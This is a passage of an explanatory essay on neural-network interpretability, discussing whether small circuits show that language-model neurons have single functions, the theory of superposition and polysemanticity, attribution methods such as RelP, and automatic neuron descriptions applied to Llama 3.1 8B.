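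*Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up, tests the method with weights set by hand. A network with 1,000 neurons per layer held 557 circuits. Each circuit used 24 neurons in a layer, or 2.4% of them, so the average neuron served about 13 circuits. Each circuit rotated its own two-dimensional vector by its own randomly chosen angle, so the tasks were independent by design. The average circuit did better than a trivial guess for the first three of five rotations, after which the accumulated errors were too large. This shows that the arrangement is possible for a few layers, but not that training produces it.

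The method also requires every circuit to use only a small fraction of the neurons. One of the researchers expects practically any scheme that computes in superposition over several layers to have the same requirement. If that's right, we should expect to find small circuits in a model whose neurons are heavily shared, so finding them is not much evidence against sharing.

### Why a circuit study cannot see a neuron's other functions

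Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on plural subjects, 1 on singular subjects and 5 on chemical formulas. A researcher looks for the verb agreement circuit using pairs of sentences, none of which contains a formula. The neuron's attribution depends on the difference of 2 between its plural and singular activations, and the activation of 5 plays no part. The researcher then tests the circuit on new pairs from the same templates, again without formulas. A good result means that the circuit works on new agreement sentences, but it provides no evidence about how the neuron responds to chemical formulas.

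Attribution can also miss triggers that are present in the data. Arora and colleagues use pairs such as "The secretaries near the cars" and the same phrase with "secretary". If a neuron responds to "near" equally in both, the difference in its activation is zero and so is its attribution. The score also misses some effects, since it stays the same when a neuron raises the logits of both verbs by the same amount or raises the logit of an unrelated word.

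The researcher includes a neuron in the circuit only if its activation differs between singular and plural sentences, so we should also expect the chosen neurons to seem to be about grammatical number.

Testing a neuron on more sentences of the same kind does not show how often it responds to other things. If we sample 3,000 tokens of general text at random and the neuron never responds to anything new, we can be about 95% confident that its other triggers make up less than one token in 1,000. We can't draw any conclusion about how common those triggers are in general text from 3,000 tokens of agreement sentences.

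In an early example of this problem, some coordinates of BERT appeared to have a different meaning in each collection of text. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that this was also because the researchers looked only at the sentences that activated each coordinate most strongly. A circuit evaluation avoids that second cause but still uses only one kind of text.

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with area MT, a region of the primate visual system whose neurons signal both motion and depth. When a monkey looks at a motionless scene, these neurons cannot signal motion. Barack (2024) argues in *Context and Neural Function* that they still have that function, distinguishing a part's competence to do something from its performance on a given occasion. Some philosophers reply that the function a part performs in the current context is what explains behaviour. Both positions seem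 reasonable for language models, depending on the purpose. A neuron label that holds only on agreement sentences is enough to explain verb agreement, but not to decide whether to delete the neuron.

### Many circuits, one job

A neuron can belong to many circuits without being polysemantic. A neuron that is active on plural nouns could help to choose between "is" and "are", between "has" and "have", and between "it" and "they". It would belong to three circuits and have the same function in each. If all 44 memberships in the calculation above were like this, the average neuron would still have a single function.

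*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* suggests that training may favour operations that can be reused across many tasks, and that this may be part of how models generalise. *Rotations in Superposition* reaches a similar idea by considering the difficulty of packing independent circuits together. A model that stores "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" doesn't need two separate circuits, because both facts can share the neurons that produce the answer "Paris". The paper also suggests, while calling this speculation, that a model like GPT-2 may not have many more independent circuits than neurons, and that its many apparent abilities may come from a smaller set of general circuits. If so, 100,000 tasks could involve far fewer than 100,000 different jobs.

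However, a part shared by two circuits does not necessarily do the same job in both. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* discusses earlier work on GPT-2 Medium, in which the circuits for two tasks shared 78% of their attention heads. One task was to identify which person in a sentence receives something, and the other was about coloured objects. The earlier researchers took the overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm, but we would see the same overlap if those heads were needed for almost every task.

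Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found an attention head that produces different outputs in different tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to name a country's capital, the head's output corresponds to words such as "cities" and "towns". When the model has to name the company behind a product, the output corresponds to "companies" and "firms". Someone who had studied only capitals would have called it a city head, although it has one function if both outputs are described as "the type of answer required".

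A neuron can't vary its output like this, because its output vector is fixed. But the reason it is active and how later layers use the vector can differ between tasks. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues hypothesized that a neuron is polysemantic because several circuits share it, and tested this on image models. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most and calculated how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to its activation. They then sorted the images into two groups by those contributions. For one neuron, this separated pictures of lipstick from those of boars, which suggests that two sets of lower neurons activate it for two different reasons.

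This is a useful test, but different causes do not always mean different functions. A neuron for plural nouns might depend on one set of earlier neurons for "cars", which ends in "s", and on another for "children". The method of Dreyer and colleagues also produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, so it would split even a neuron with one function. The researcher still has to judge whether the groups are unrelated.

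The same debate exists about the brain. De Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, review evidence that most brain regions take part in many behaviours. Dividing the brain into smaller parts may reduce this overlap but does not remove it. Even single neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* can have a sensory or a motor role depending on the context. Cathy Price and Karl Friston have argued that a brain region may have many functions in one sense and a single one in another, much like the neuron for plurals. *The Brain's Heterogeneous Functional Landscape* (2022) replies that this does not work as a general account, because different areas are multifunctional in different ways. I see no reason to expect the neurons of a language model to be more uniform, so we probably have to settle neuron by neuron whether reuse amounts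 to polysemanticity.

Large circuits don't imply polysemantic neurons either. A model could store the capitals of 190 countries with one neuron for each country. Its circuit for naming capitals would need all 190 neurons, although each has exactly one function.

### What would make the inference valid

Three further premises would be enough to show that a neuron has a single function:

1. Within each task, one description fits the neuron on all of the task's inputs.
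2. The description is the same for every task in which the neuron matters.
3. The tasks together cover every input on which the neuron is active or affects the output.

Researchers usually collect examples of one task and look for one circuit, so it is easy to take the first premise for granted. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show how this can go wrong. They mixed two tasks in equal parts, simple addition and remembering which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The circuit they found was largely a combination of the two tasks' separate circuits, since most of its connections belonged to only one of them. It had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, while the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition.

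What people regard as one task may also be several, with different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. It worked in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs. For 86 pairs it worked in one direction, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other, and for seven it worked in neither. These results show that a high faithfulness score does not guarantee a single mechanism. They do not show that individual neurons change roles within a task, because the units studied were attention heads and whole MLP layers.

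The second premise would hold automatically if no neuron belonged to more than one circuit. But with circuits of 200 neurons, Llama 3.1 8B has room for only 2,293 tasks without sharing neurons. With more tasks, some circuits must share neurons, and someone has to check that each shared neuron does the same job in every circuit it belongs to. The third premise is the hardest to establish because nobody has a complete list of tasks.

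None of the three premises is about circuit size, so all three could be true of a model with 50,000-neuron circuits and false of a model with 20-neuron circuits. Small circuits still help in practice because researchers have fewer neurons to check for each task.

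## Why can a neuron that rarely fires still have several meanings?

The size of a circuit doesn't limit how many functions its neurons have, and a neuron that rarely fires can also have several. A neuron that is active on only one token in 200 may detect one rare thing, but it may equally well detect five things that are each rarer.

Suppose that five features each occur on 0.1% of tokens, independently of each other, and that a neuron is active whenever at least one of them is present. The neuron then has five meanings but is active on only 1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5% of tokens. It also almost never represents two features at once, because two or more coincide on only 0.001% of tokens, or about 0.2% of those that activate the neuron. If each feature occurred on 20% of tokens instead, the neuron would be active on 67% of tokens, and 39% of those would contain at least two of the features.

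A neuron's firing rate only loosely limits how many meanings it can have. A feature that occurs once per million tokens appears 10 million times in 10 trillion tokens of training text, which is probably often enough for a model to learn it. A neuron that is active on 0.5% of tokens could respond to 5,000 such features.

A neuron can also have very different meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The best-developed explanation for neurons like this is superposition.

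### Superposition and interference

A layer with m neurons can have at most m directions that are all perpendicular to each other. If a model represents more than m features, which is called superposition, some of their directions must overlap. When one feature is present, the features whose directions overlap with it then seem to be slightly present too. This error is called interference. Superposition is worthwhile when the benefit of the extra features is greater than the harm from interference.

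Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade-off in a small network that compresses n feature values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, and column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. Each feature is absent (xᵢ = 0) with probability S and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

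L = average over inputs of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Before the bias and the ReLU, the network's estimate of feature i is

(wᵢ·wᵢ)xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. The interference is zero if wᵢ is perpendicular to the direction of every other feature present.

In one experiment, the network had five dimensions for 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always present, the network represented the five most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the other 15. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important ones. The overlapping features first appeared in antipodal pairs, which are two features with exactly opposite directions. A version of the network without the ReLU never represented more than five features,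 however rare they were.

### Why rarity makes sharing cheap

In the simplest case, two features share one dimension. Representing them in opposite directions, as an antipodal pair, gives h = x₁ − x₂, and the network estimates x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the error when each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise.

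If only the first feature is present, h is 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is present, h is −1 and the estimates are again correct. If both are present, they cancel, so the network estimates that both are absent and the squared error is 2. This happens with probability p², so the average error is 2p². If the network instead used the dimension for one feature alone and always guessed 0 for the other, the average error would be p.

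Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.1, the errors are 0.02 for sharing and 0.1 for a dedicated dimension. At p = 0.001, they are 0.000002 and 0.001, so the error from sharing is 500 times smaller.

The ReLU is essential here. Without it, the network would estimate x₂ as −1 whenever only x₁ was present. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of an antipodal pair recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. (For the same reason, a linear probe can do badly on a feature that the model represents well.)

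With more features the argument is much the same. Elhage and colleagues group the terms of the loss by how many features are present:

L = (1−S)ⁿLₙ + … + (1−S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + SⁿL₀

where Lₖ collects the loss on inputs with exactly k features. As S approaches 1, the terms for two or more features shrink fastest, leaving L₁ and L₀. When only one feature is present, interference affects only the estimates of absent features, whose correct value is 0. The ReLU removes interference that is negative, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive interference as well, although it also shrinks the real signals a little. The remaining cost comes mostly from coincidences, whose probability falls as p², while the cost of ignoring a feature falls only as p.

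This also suggests why a neuron's meanings are so often unrelated. Interference does the least damage between features that seldom occur together, such as those from different kinds of text, like citations and Korean. Features that often occur together are harder to predict. Shi and colleagues note that these may need separate directions, but that in some models they share a direction and help reconstruct each other.

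No nonlinearity acts on the coordinates of h in this network, so they are not neurons in the sense used here. The antipodal pair example still applies directly to a gated MLP, where a neuron can be strongly positive for one feature and strongly negative for another. A ReLU neuron is never negative, so if it responds to both features it must be positive for both, and identifying which one is present requires the activations of other neurons.

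### Codes that share neurons

Suppose a layer has 10 neurons and represents each concept by activating two of them. There are 10 × 9/2 = 45 possible pairs, so the layer can represent 45 concepts. Each neuron belongs to nine pairs, one with each of the other neurons, so it has nine meanings. If each concept occurs on 0.1% of tokens, each neuron is active on about 0.9% of tokens.

A later neuron can recover a concept by checking that both of its neurons are active. For the concept with neurons 1 and 2, it computes

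ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

If a concept activates neurons 1 and 2, a later neuron can detect it by adding their activations, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. When the concept is present, the later neuron outputs ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. When a concept that activates neurons 1 and 3 is present instead, it outputs ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. In a transformer, the later neuron reads from a direction in the residual stream that the output vectors of neurons 1 and 2 both point along, and its bias is negative enough that neither neuron alone activates it.

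In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) base a theory of how networks compute on this operation. A feature that depends on two inputs has a code, a set of neurons that all receive both inputs and compute the same combination of them. The codes for different features overlap in a few neurons.

The code with 45 pairs works perfectly when only one concept is present. If the concepts {1, 3} and {2, 4} are both present, all four neurons are active, and the later layer also detects {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, which are absent. With 45 independent concepts that each occur on 0.1% of tokens, this causes few errors, because only about 2% of the tokens with any concept have more than one.

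Using more neurons for each concept can let a layer represent more concepts at the same time. With 16 neurons, one can choose 20 sets of four so that any two sets share at most one neuron, and each neuron belongs to five sets. A later neuron adds up the four activations for its concept and subtracts 3. Each other concept present adds at most 1 to the sum, so the later neuron stays at zero unless its own concept is present or at least four others are. The layer can therefore represent any three concepts at once without false detections. However, the 16 neurons represent only 20 concepts this way, compared with 120 if each concept had two neurons.

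Even extreme activation sparsity does little to limit how many meanings a neuron can have in a large language model. The 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B form about 103 million pairs. If each pair stood for a different concept and the layer represented one concept at a time, only two neurons would be active at once, but each neuron would have 14,335 meanings. This example is hypothetical, and nothing suggests that Llama represents concepts this way.

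*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives limits for less artificial codes. It analyses when the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, given features that are either present or absent, correctly identifies all those present. If the features occur at random and their directions are well separated, the network almost always succeeds with up to about m/log n features present, where m is the number of dimensions and n the total number of features. If the directions are spread as evenly as possible, it succeeds for every combination of up to about √m features. With 14,336 dimensions and a million features, these limits are roughly 1,000 and 120, but they leave out constant factors that could change both numbers considerably.

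Both limits apply to how many features can be present at once. The total number of features has only a small effect on the first limit, because it enters through a logarithm. Sparse activation on each input therefore lets a layer represent far more features than it has neurons.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues use three colours in two dimensions to show what happens without this sparsity. Red, green and blue point in directions 120 degrees apart, so equal amounts of all three cancel. A dark red made of 1/3 red then has exactly the same representation as a salmon made of full red with 2/3 each of green and blue, so no later layer could distinguish them.

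Storing features is also easier than computing new ones. Shi and colleagues report a proof by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit that, for certain families of logical tasks, a layer with m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m outputs. This limit is much stricter than the one on storage, but it still allows many more outputs than neurons.

Language models seem to use codes of this general kind in their early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that small combinations of polysemantic neurons in Pythia represent compound terms such as "social security". They also suggest, based on the model's weights, that the first quarter of MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest. The evidence from the weights is indirect because it relies on signs of superposition seen in toy models, such as negative biases.

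### How features divide a limited space

Superposition does not mean that all features share. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. In an antipodal pair of equal length, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three features spread evenly over two dimensions each have 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions, so giving more to one feature usually leaves less for the others.

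When the loss is as low as possible, a little extra capacity would reduce it by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. Otherwise, moving some capacity from one feature to another would reduce the loss further. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity reduces the loss by more than this common amount all the way up to a capacity of 1, and gets no capacity if the reduction is smaller than this even when starting from zero.

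Whether features share a dimension depends on how the benefit of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. Splitting a dimension between features is best if the first half reduces the loss more than the second half, while giving one feature the whole dimension and dropping another is best if the second half reduces it more. Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network with squared activations and independent features, where the answer depends on the features' kurtosis. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. It is 3 for a normal distribution. For a feature that is usually zero and otherwise +a or −a with equal chance, it is 1/p, where p is how often the feature is nonzero.

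If the kurtosis κ is above 3, the best capacity for a feature of importance vᵢ is

Cᵢ = [(κ − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (κ − 3)

rounded up to 0 or down to 1 if it falls outside that range. The number λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the available dimensions.

Suppose a model has two dimensions to represent four features with importances 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Each feature is nonzero one time in 11, so its kurtosis κ is 11. The best solution has λ = 0.83 and gives the first feature a full dimension, the two middle features half a dimension each, and the last feature nothing. If the kurtosis were below 3, the best solution would represent only the first feature and one of the middle ones.

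Features share a dimension when their importance is between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ. The lower limit is 22% of λ for features that are nonzero 10% of the time, but only 0.2% of λ for features that are nonzero 0.1% of the time. So as features become rarer, many that would otherwise be ignored become worth representing in a shared dimension.

Elhage and colleagues found similar behaviour in a different model. Five equally rare and equally important features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon. Making one feature more frequent pushed the others away from it. Making it rarer drew them closer, and past a certain point the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two antipodal pairs.

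A feature with a capacity of 1 has a direction to itself, but it can still activate several neurons. The network that Scherlis and colleagues solved outputs a sum of squares over its neurons, so rotating the activations doesn't change the output. The theory predicts which features share directions, but something else has to line those directions up with neurons.

### One active neuron at a time

A code in which concepts share neurons needs at least two active neurons for each concept. Allowing only one active neuron at a time is therefore a natural remedy, because a later layer would have no combinations to read. Bricken and colleagues trained models with this restriction, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. They explain this result with an example about the loss function.

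Language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each is always followed by its own token.

If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when it is on. When it is off, the model has to divide its prediction equally between three tokens, which gives a loss of ln 3. The average loss is therefore (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose between, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Giving the neuron two meanings therefore lowers the loss, even though the model has no combinations of active neurons and so no superposition.

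The same thing happens with more neurons. Suppose a model has K neurons, at most one of which is active at a time, and there are 2K equally common contexts, each with its own next token. If each neuron covers one context, the model predicts the next token perfectly in half of the contexts. In the other K contexts, no neuron is active and the model has to spread its prediction over K tokens, so the average loss across all contexts is (1/2) ln K. If each neuron covers two contexts, the loss is ln 2 for any K.

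| Neurons (K) | One context per neuron | Two contexts per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.45 | 0.69 |

Pairing two unrelated meanings in each neuron works better than the alternative when the number of neurons, K, is greater than 4. Each neuron is active on only one token in K, so with 1,000 neurons, each one fires on just 0.1% of tokens but still has two meanings.

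A group of s contexts that the model cannot distinguish adds s ln s to the total loss. This grows faster than s, so one large group of neglected contexts adds more loss than the same contexts split into many small groups. The best solution also uses the state in which no neuron is active to represent one or two contexts. When we account for this, giving at least one neuron two meanings already reduces the loss at K = 3.

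Giving a neuron two meanings can also reduce the loss when its contexts are not equally common. Suppose K common contexts make up 99% of the text and K rare ones make up 1%. If the neurons cover only the common contexts, the loss is 0.01 × ln K. If each neuron covers one common context and one rare one, the loss is about 0.056, because a neuron's activation now leaves a 1% chance that the rare token comes next. Pairing therefore gives the lower loss once K is above about 270, even though the second meaning accounts for only 1% of each neuron's activity.

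The result depends on the loss function. With squared error, both solutions in the example with four features have the same average error, 1/2. A group of s contexts adds s − 1 to the total squared error, so the total depends on the number of groups, not on how evenly the contexts are divided between them. Bricken and colleagues say that squared error can even favour single meanings when some features are more important than others.

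These calculations assume that the active neuron is the model's only information about the next token. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries information past the MLP layer, and later layers may use it to tell two paired contexts apart. Pairing contexts then harms prediction less, but so does leaving a context without a neuron. The example therefore proves that neurons can have several meanings even when only one is active at a time, but we can't use it to estimate how many neurons in a real model do. Bricken and colleagues conclude more broadly that changes to the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. They base this on their failed attempts as well as the example, and it is a judgement about what training tends to favour, not a proven result.

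### Several meanings without a shortage of neurons

Neurons can become polysemantic, or have several meanings, when a model has fewer neurons than features, but this can also happen when there are enough neurons for every feature.

Shi and colleagues give the simplest case. A layer with two neurons represents two features in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the features do not interfere and the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. A privileged basis makes this arrangement less likely but does not rule it out.

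Chance at the start of training can also give a neuron several meanings. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) studied a network much like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but with at least as many hidden neurons as features and a penalty on the total size of the activations. Each training input contained exactly one feature.

The weights start random. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, while the benefit of reconstructing the feature pushes each weight up in proportion to its size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink, until each feature is represented by a single neuron, usually the one that started with the largest weight for it.

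Two features have the same initial winner with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so about n²/(2m) pairs should collide. In half of these collisions, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs, and the ReLU at the output separates the features as it does for an antipodal pair. Both features can then stay on the neuron, so we should expect about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons at the end of training.

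With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons if there are 256 neurons in total, and four if there are 4,096. Experiments over this range roughly matched the formula. The expected number falls slowly as neurons are added, reaching one only at about 16,000 neurons.

In the trained network, every input activates exactly one neuron, so activations are as sparse as they can be. The sparsity penalty also causes the collisions, because it forces each feature onto a single neuron but doesn't ensure that different features get different neurons.

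A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report of this work, objected that the result probably depends on two features never occurring together. If they sometimes did, sharing a neuron would hurt performance, and training might separate them. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters, but replied that most unrelated features very rarely occur together. This is plausible because features in language are rare, though the experiments did not vary how often features coincide. The researchers also acknowledge that this kind of penalty is uncommon in practice, so the formula is not an estimate for language models.

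Adler and colleagues found the same thing without such a penalty. They trained a network with 16 hidden neurons to decide whether a list of 16 true-or-false inputs contained at least one of eight specific pairs. The network learned overlapping codes for the pairs, even though it had enough neurons to give each pair its own. The code for inputs 3 and 11 used neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and neuron 4 responded to four different pairs.

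The network could still distinguish real pairs from false ones. Inputs 3 and 4 are not a pair, but both activate neurons 0 and 4, which produces some evidence for "true". Neuron 3, which counts as evidence for "false", cancels this small signal. A real pair such as 3 and 11 activates all six neurons of its code, which produces much more evidence for "true".

Adler and colleagues think training is more likely to reach an overlapping solution, and then stay there, because there are far more ways to solve the task with overlapping codes than with one neuron per pair. This is a hypothesis they have not proved. Nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in language models comes from chance and how much from a shortage of neurons.

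### When theory predicts one feature per neuron

A feature has its own neuron only if its direction does not overlap with those of other features and also lines up with the neuron. The theory of capacity covers the first condition. A feature is likely to get its own direction if it is much more important than most others, or if the model has enough dimensions for everything it represents. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues solved, features that are active much of the time also do not share dimensions, although some of them are not represented.

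The second condition, that features align with individual neurons, requires a privileged basis, which a nonlinearity or a penalty on activations can provide. The first condition, that features don't interfere with each other, is not enough. The toy network without a ReLU meets it for the features it represents, but nothing makes the network align those features with individual coordinates. Even if the solution with the lowest possible loss meets both conditions, the collisions that Lecomte and colleagues describe can keep training from reaching it.

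These predictions broadly fit what Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia. The French neuron and their other best candidates for a single function are mostly in the middle layers. Whether a document is in French is an important feature because it affects the prediction of every token in the document. The phrases that share neurons in the early layers are far more numerous, and each matters on only a few tokens.

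## What do small circuits in ordinary models show about their neurons?

A neuron can have several meanings no matter how small its circuits are, so only experiments can show how often this happens in real models. Most circuit studies have not examined neurons. The abstract of *Sparse Feature Circuits* gives the usual reason, which is that neurons are polysemantic and hard to interpret. Researchers have mostly built circuits from the units of sparse autoencoders instead. But Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were as small and as faithful as circuits of autoencoder units. They did this by changing where they measured the neurons and how they chose them, without changing the model or the number of functions each neuron has.

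### Measuring before the down-projection

The first change, using the coordinates of h instead of those of the MLP output m, accounts for the hundredfold reduction in circuit size. For example, suppose one neuron carries the signal that a noun is plural. A circuit built from h needs only that neuron. The down-projection turns its activation into a vector with 4,096 coordinates, most of them nonzero, so a circuit built from m may need thousands of units to carry the same signal.

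The attribution scores fit this explanation. Scores for h were more extreme than those for m, so fewer units add up to the same effect. The highest-scoring coordinates of m were concentrated in the last two layers, while those of h came from throughout the model. Arora and colleagues found the same hundredfold difference in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and a similar pattern in the 9B version.

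### Choosing neurons with RelP

With integrated gradients, circuits built from neurons still had to be somewhat larger than those built from autoencoder units, but switching to RelP closed the gap. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, which Arora and colleagues developed independently at about the same time.

Ordinary gradients can give misleading attributions for the activation function SiLU. SiLU(z) is z multiplied by sigmoid(z), which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. At z = −1.28, SiLU reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, and its gradient is zero. Attribution based on that gradient assigns zero to whatever produced z, although setting z to zero would change the output by about 0.28. RelP holds the sigmoid fixed at its current value, 0.218. This makes SiLU a straight line with a slope of 0.218, so the attribution is −1.28 × 0.218, or about −0.28,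 which matches SiLU's output.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a sentence and record its activations.
2. Replace each nonlinear operation with a simpler one that gives the same result on this sentence. This means fixing the sigmoids in SiLU, the attention weights, and the number by which each normalisation step divides.
3. Calculate the gradient of the score s through this replacement model, halving it wherever a gated MLP multiplies two values together.
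4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference in its activation between the two sentences of a pair, and average over all pairs.

Halving the gradients prevents double counting. If a gated neuron multiplies 2 by 3, its activation is 6. The gradient for each factor is the other factor, so multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 for each, a total of 12. With the gradients halved, each product is 3 and the total equals the activation.

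Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked how well the estimates predict real interventions. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to work out who receives an object, and replaced activations from one prompt with those from the other. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.006 with ordinary gradients and 0.956 with RelP. (These were effects of whole MLP outputs, not of single neurons.)

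Arora and colleagues used RelP only to choose neurons, then tested the circuits by ablation in the original model. Errors in RelP's approximation could therefore make a circuit larger than necessary, but could not make a bad circuit do well in the ablation test. Each RelP score depends on values fixed at one sentence, so it estimates only what a neuron contributed on that sentence.

### The agreement circuit

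The agreement benchmark has four versions, which differ in what stands between the subject and the verb:

| Version | Sentence beginning | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

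In the last two versions, a neuron that tracked only the most recent noun would often favour the wrong verb, such as "have" instead of "has" after "The secretary near the cars".

Averaged over these versions, roughly 200 neurons, about 0.04% of the model's MLP neurons, gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues also found small circuits of neurons when they calculated attribution without the second sentence of each pair, comparing each neuron's activation with zero instead.

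The connections between the neurons are less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. That averages 100 connections per neuron, so even a circuit with few neurons can be hard to follow.

### Automatic descriptions

Arora and colleagues interpreted the neurons in their circuits using a database from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The database has separate descriptions of positive and negative activations for every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model.

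The excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly came from a large collection of chats and web pages. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini read 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the most active tokens marked, and wrote a short description. It did this 25 times for each neuron's positive activations and 25 times for its negative ones. Another model, the simulator, used each description to predict the neuron's activations on 25 new excerpts. The description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations went into the database.

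This selection matters because the candidate descriptions vary widely. Five descriptions of one neuron in the last layer scored from 0.01 to 0.86. The best one listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". Another, which scored 0.08, mentioned stability and reliability, apparently because the explainer treated a pattern of letters as a topic.

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. With a simulator that had no special training for the task, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions are therefore about as good as the expert's, but both leave much of the variation in activations unexplained.

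The scoring also gives little reward for mentioning a neuron's second meaning. Of the 25 excerpts used for scoring, 20 were those that activated the neuron most strongly and five were random. If a weaker second meaning appeared in one excerpt in 100, there would be a 5% chance that any of the five random excerpts contained it. A description could omit that meaning and still get an excellent score.

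Descriptions can also be too broad. EleutherAI, a research organisation, gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only "stop" can still score well, because this kind of scoring gives more weight to covering all of a unit's activations than to excluding other text.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions do not cover a neuron's full behaviour. Neurons with high attribution for a particular answer can have activations below the range the descriptions cover. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and suggest superposition as a possible cause.

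### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues used these descriptions to study how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The expected reasoning goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. An earlier study had found these steps in one of Anthropic's Claude models, using learned features instead of neurons.

They scored this task by summing the logits of the five most likely next tokens. They kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of this sum, which gave 257 neurons. They also excluded 12 neurons that were always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset. Seven of these 12 still appear in their results for another task, inferring a user's gender, where each accounts for roughly 3–14% of the score. A neuron that is always active may have a single function, such as supplying a constant, but a circuit that omits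 it lists only some of the neurons the answer depends on.

Arora and colleagues picked 23 of the 257 neurons by hand because their descriptions were particularly meaningful. They sorted these into six groups: six neurons for "capital", six for "state", two for Dallas, two for Texas, four for "say a capital" and three for "say Austin". The groups match the steps in the Claude study.

They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by −4, −2, −1, 0, 2 or 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's most likely answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. This is good evidence that these groups affect the answer, although multiplying activations by −4 or 4 can push them well outside their normal range.

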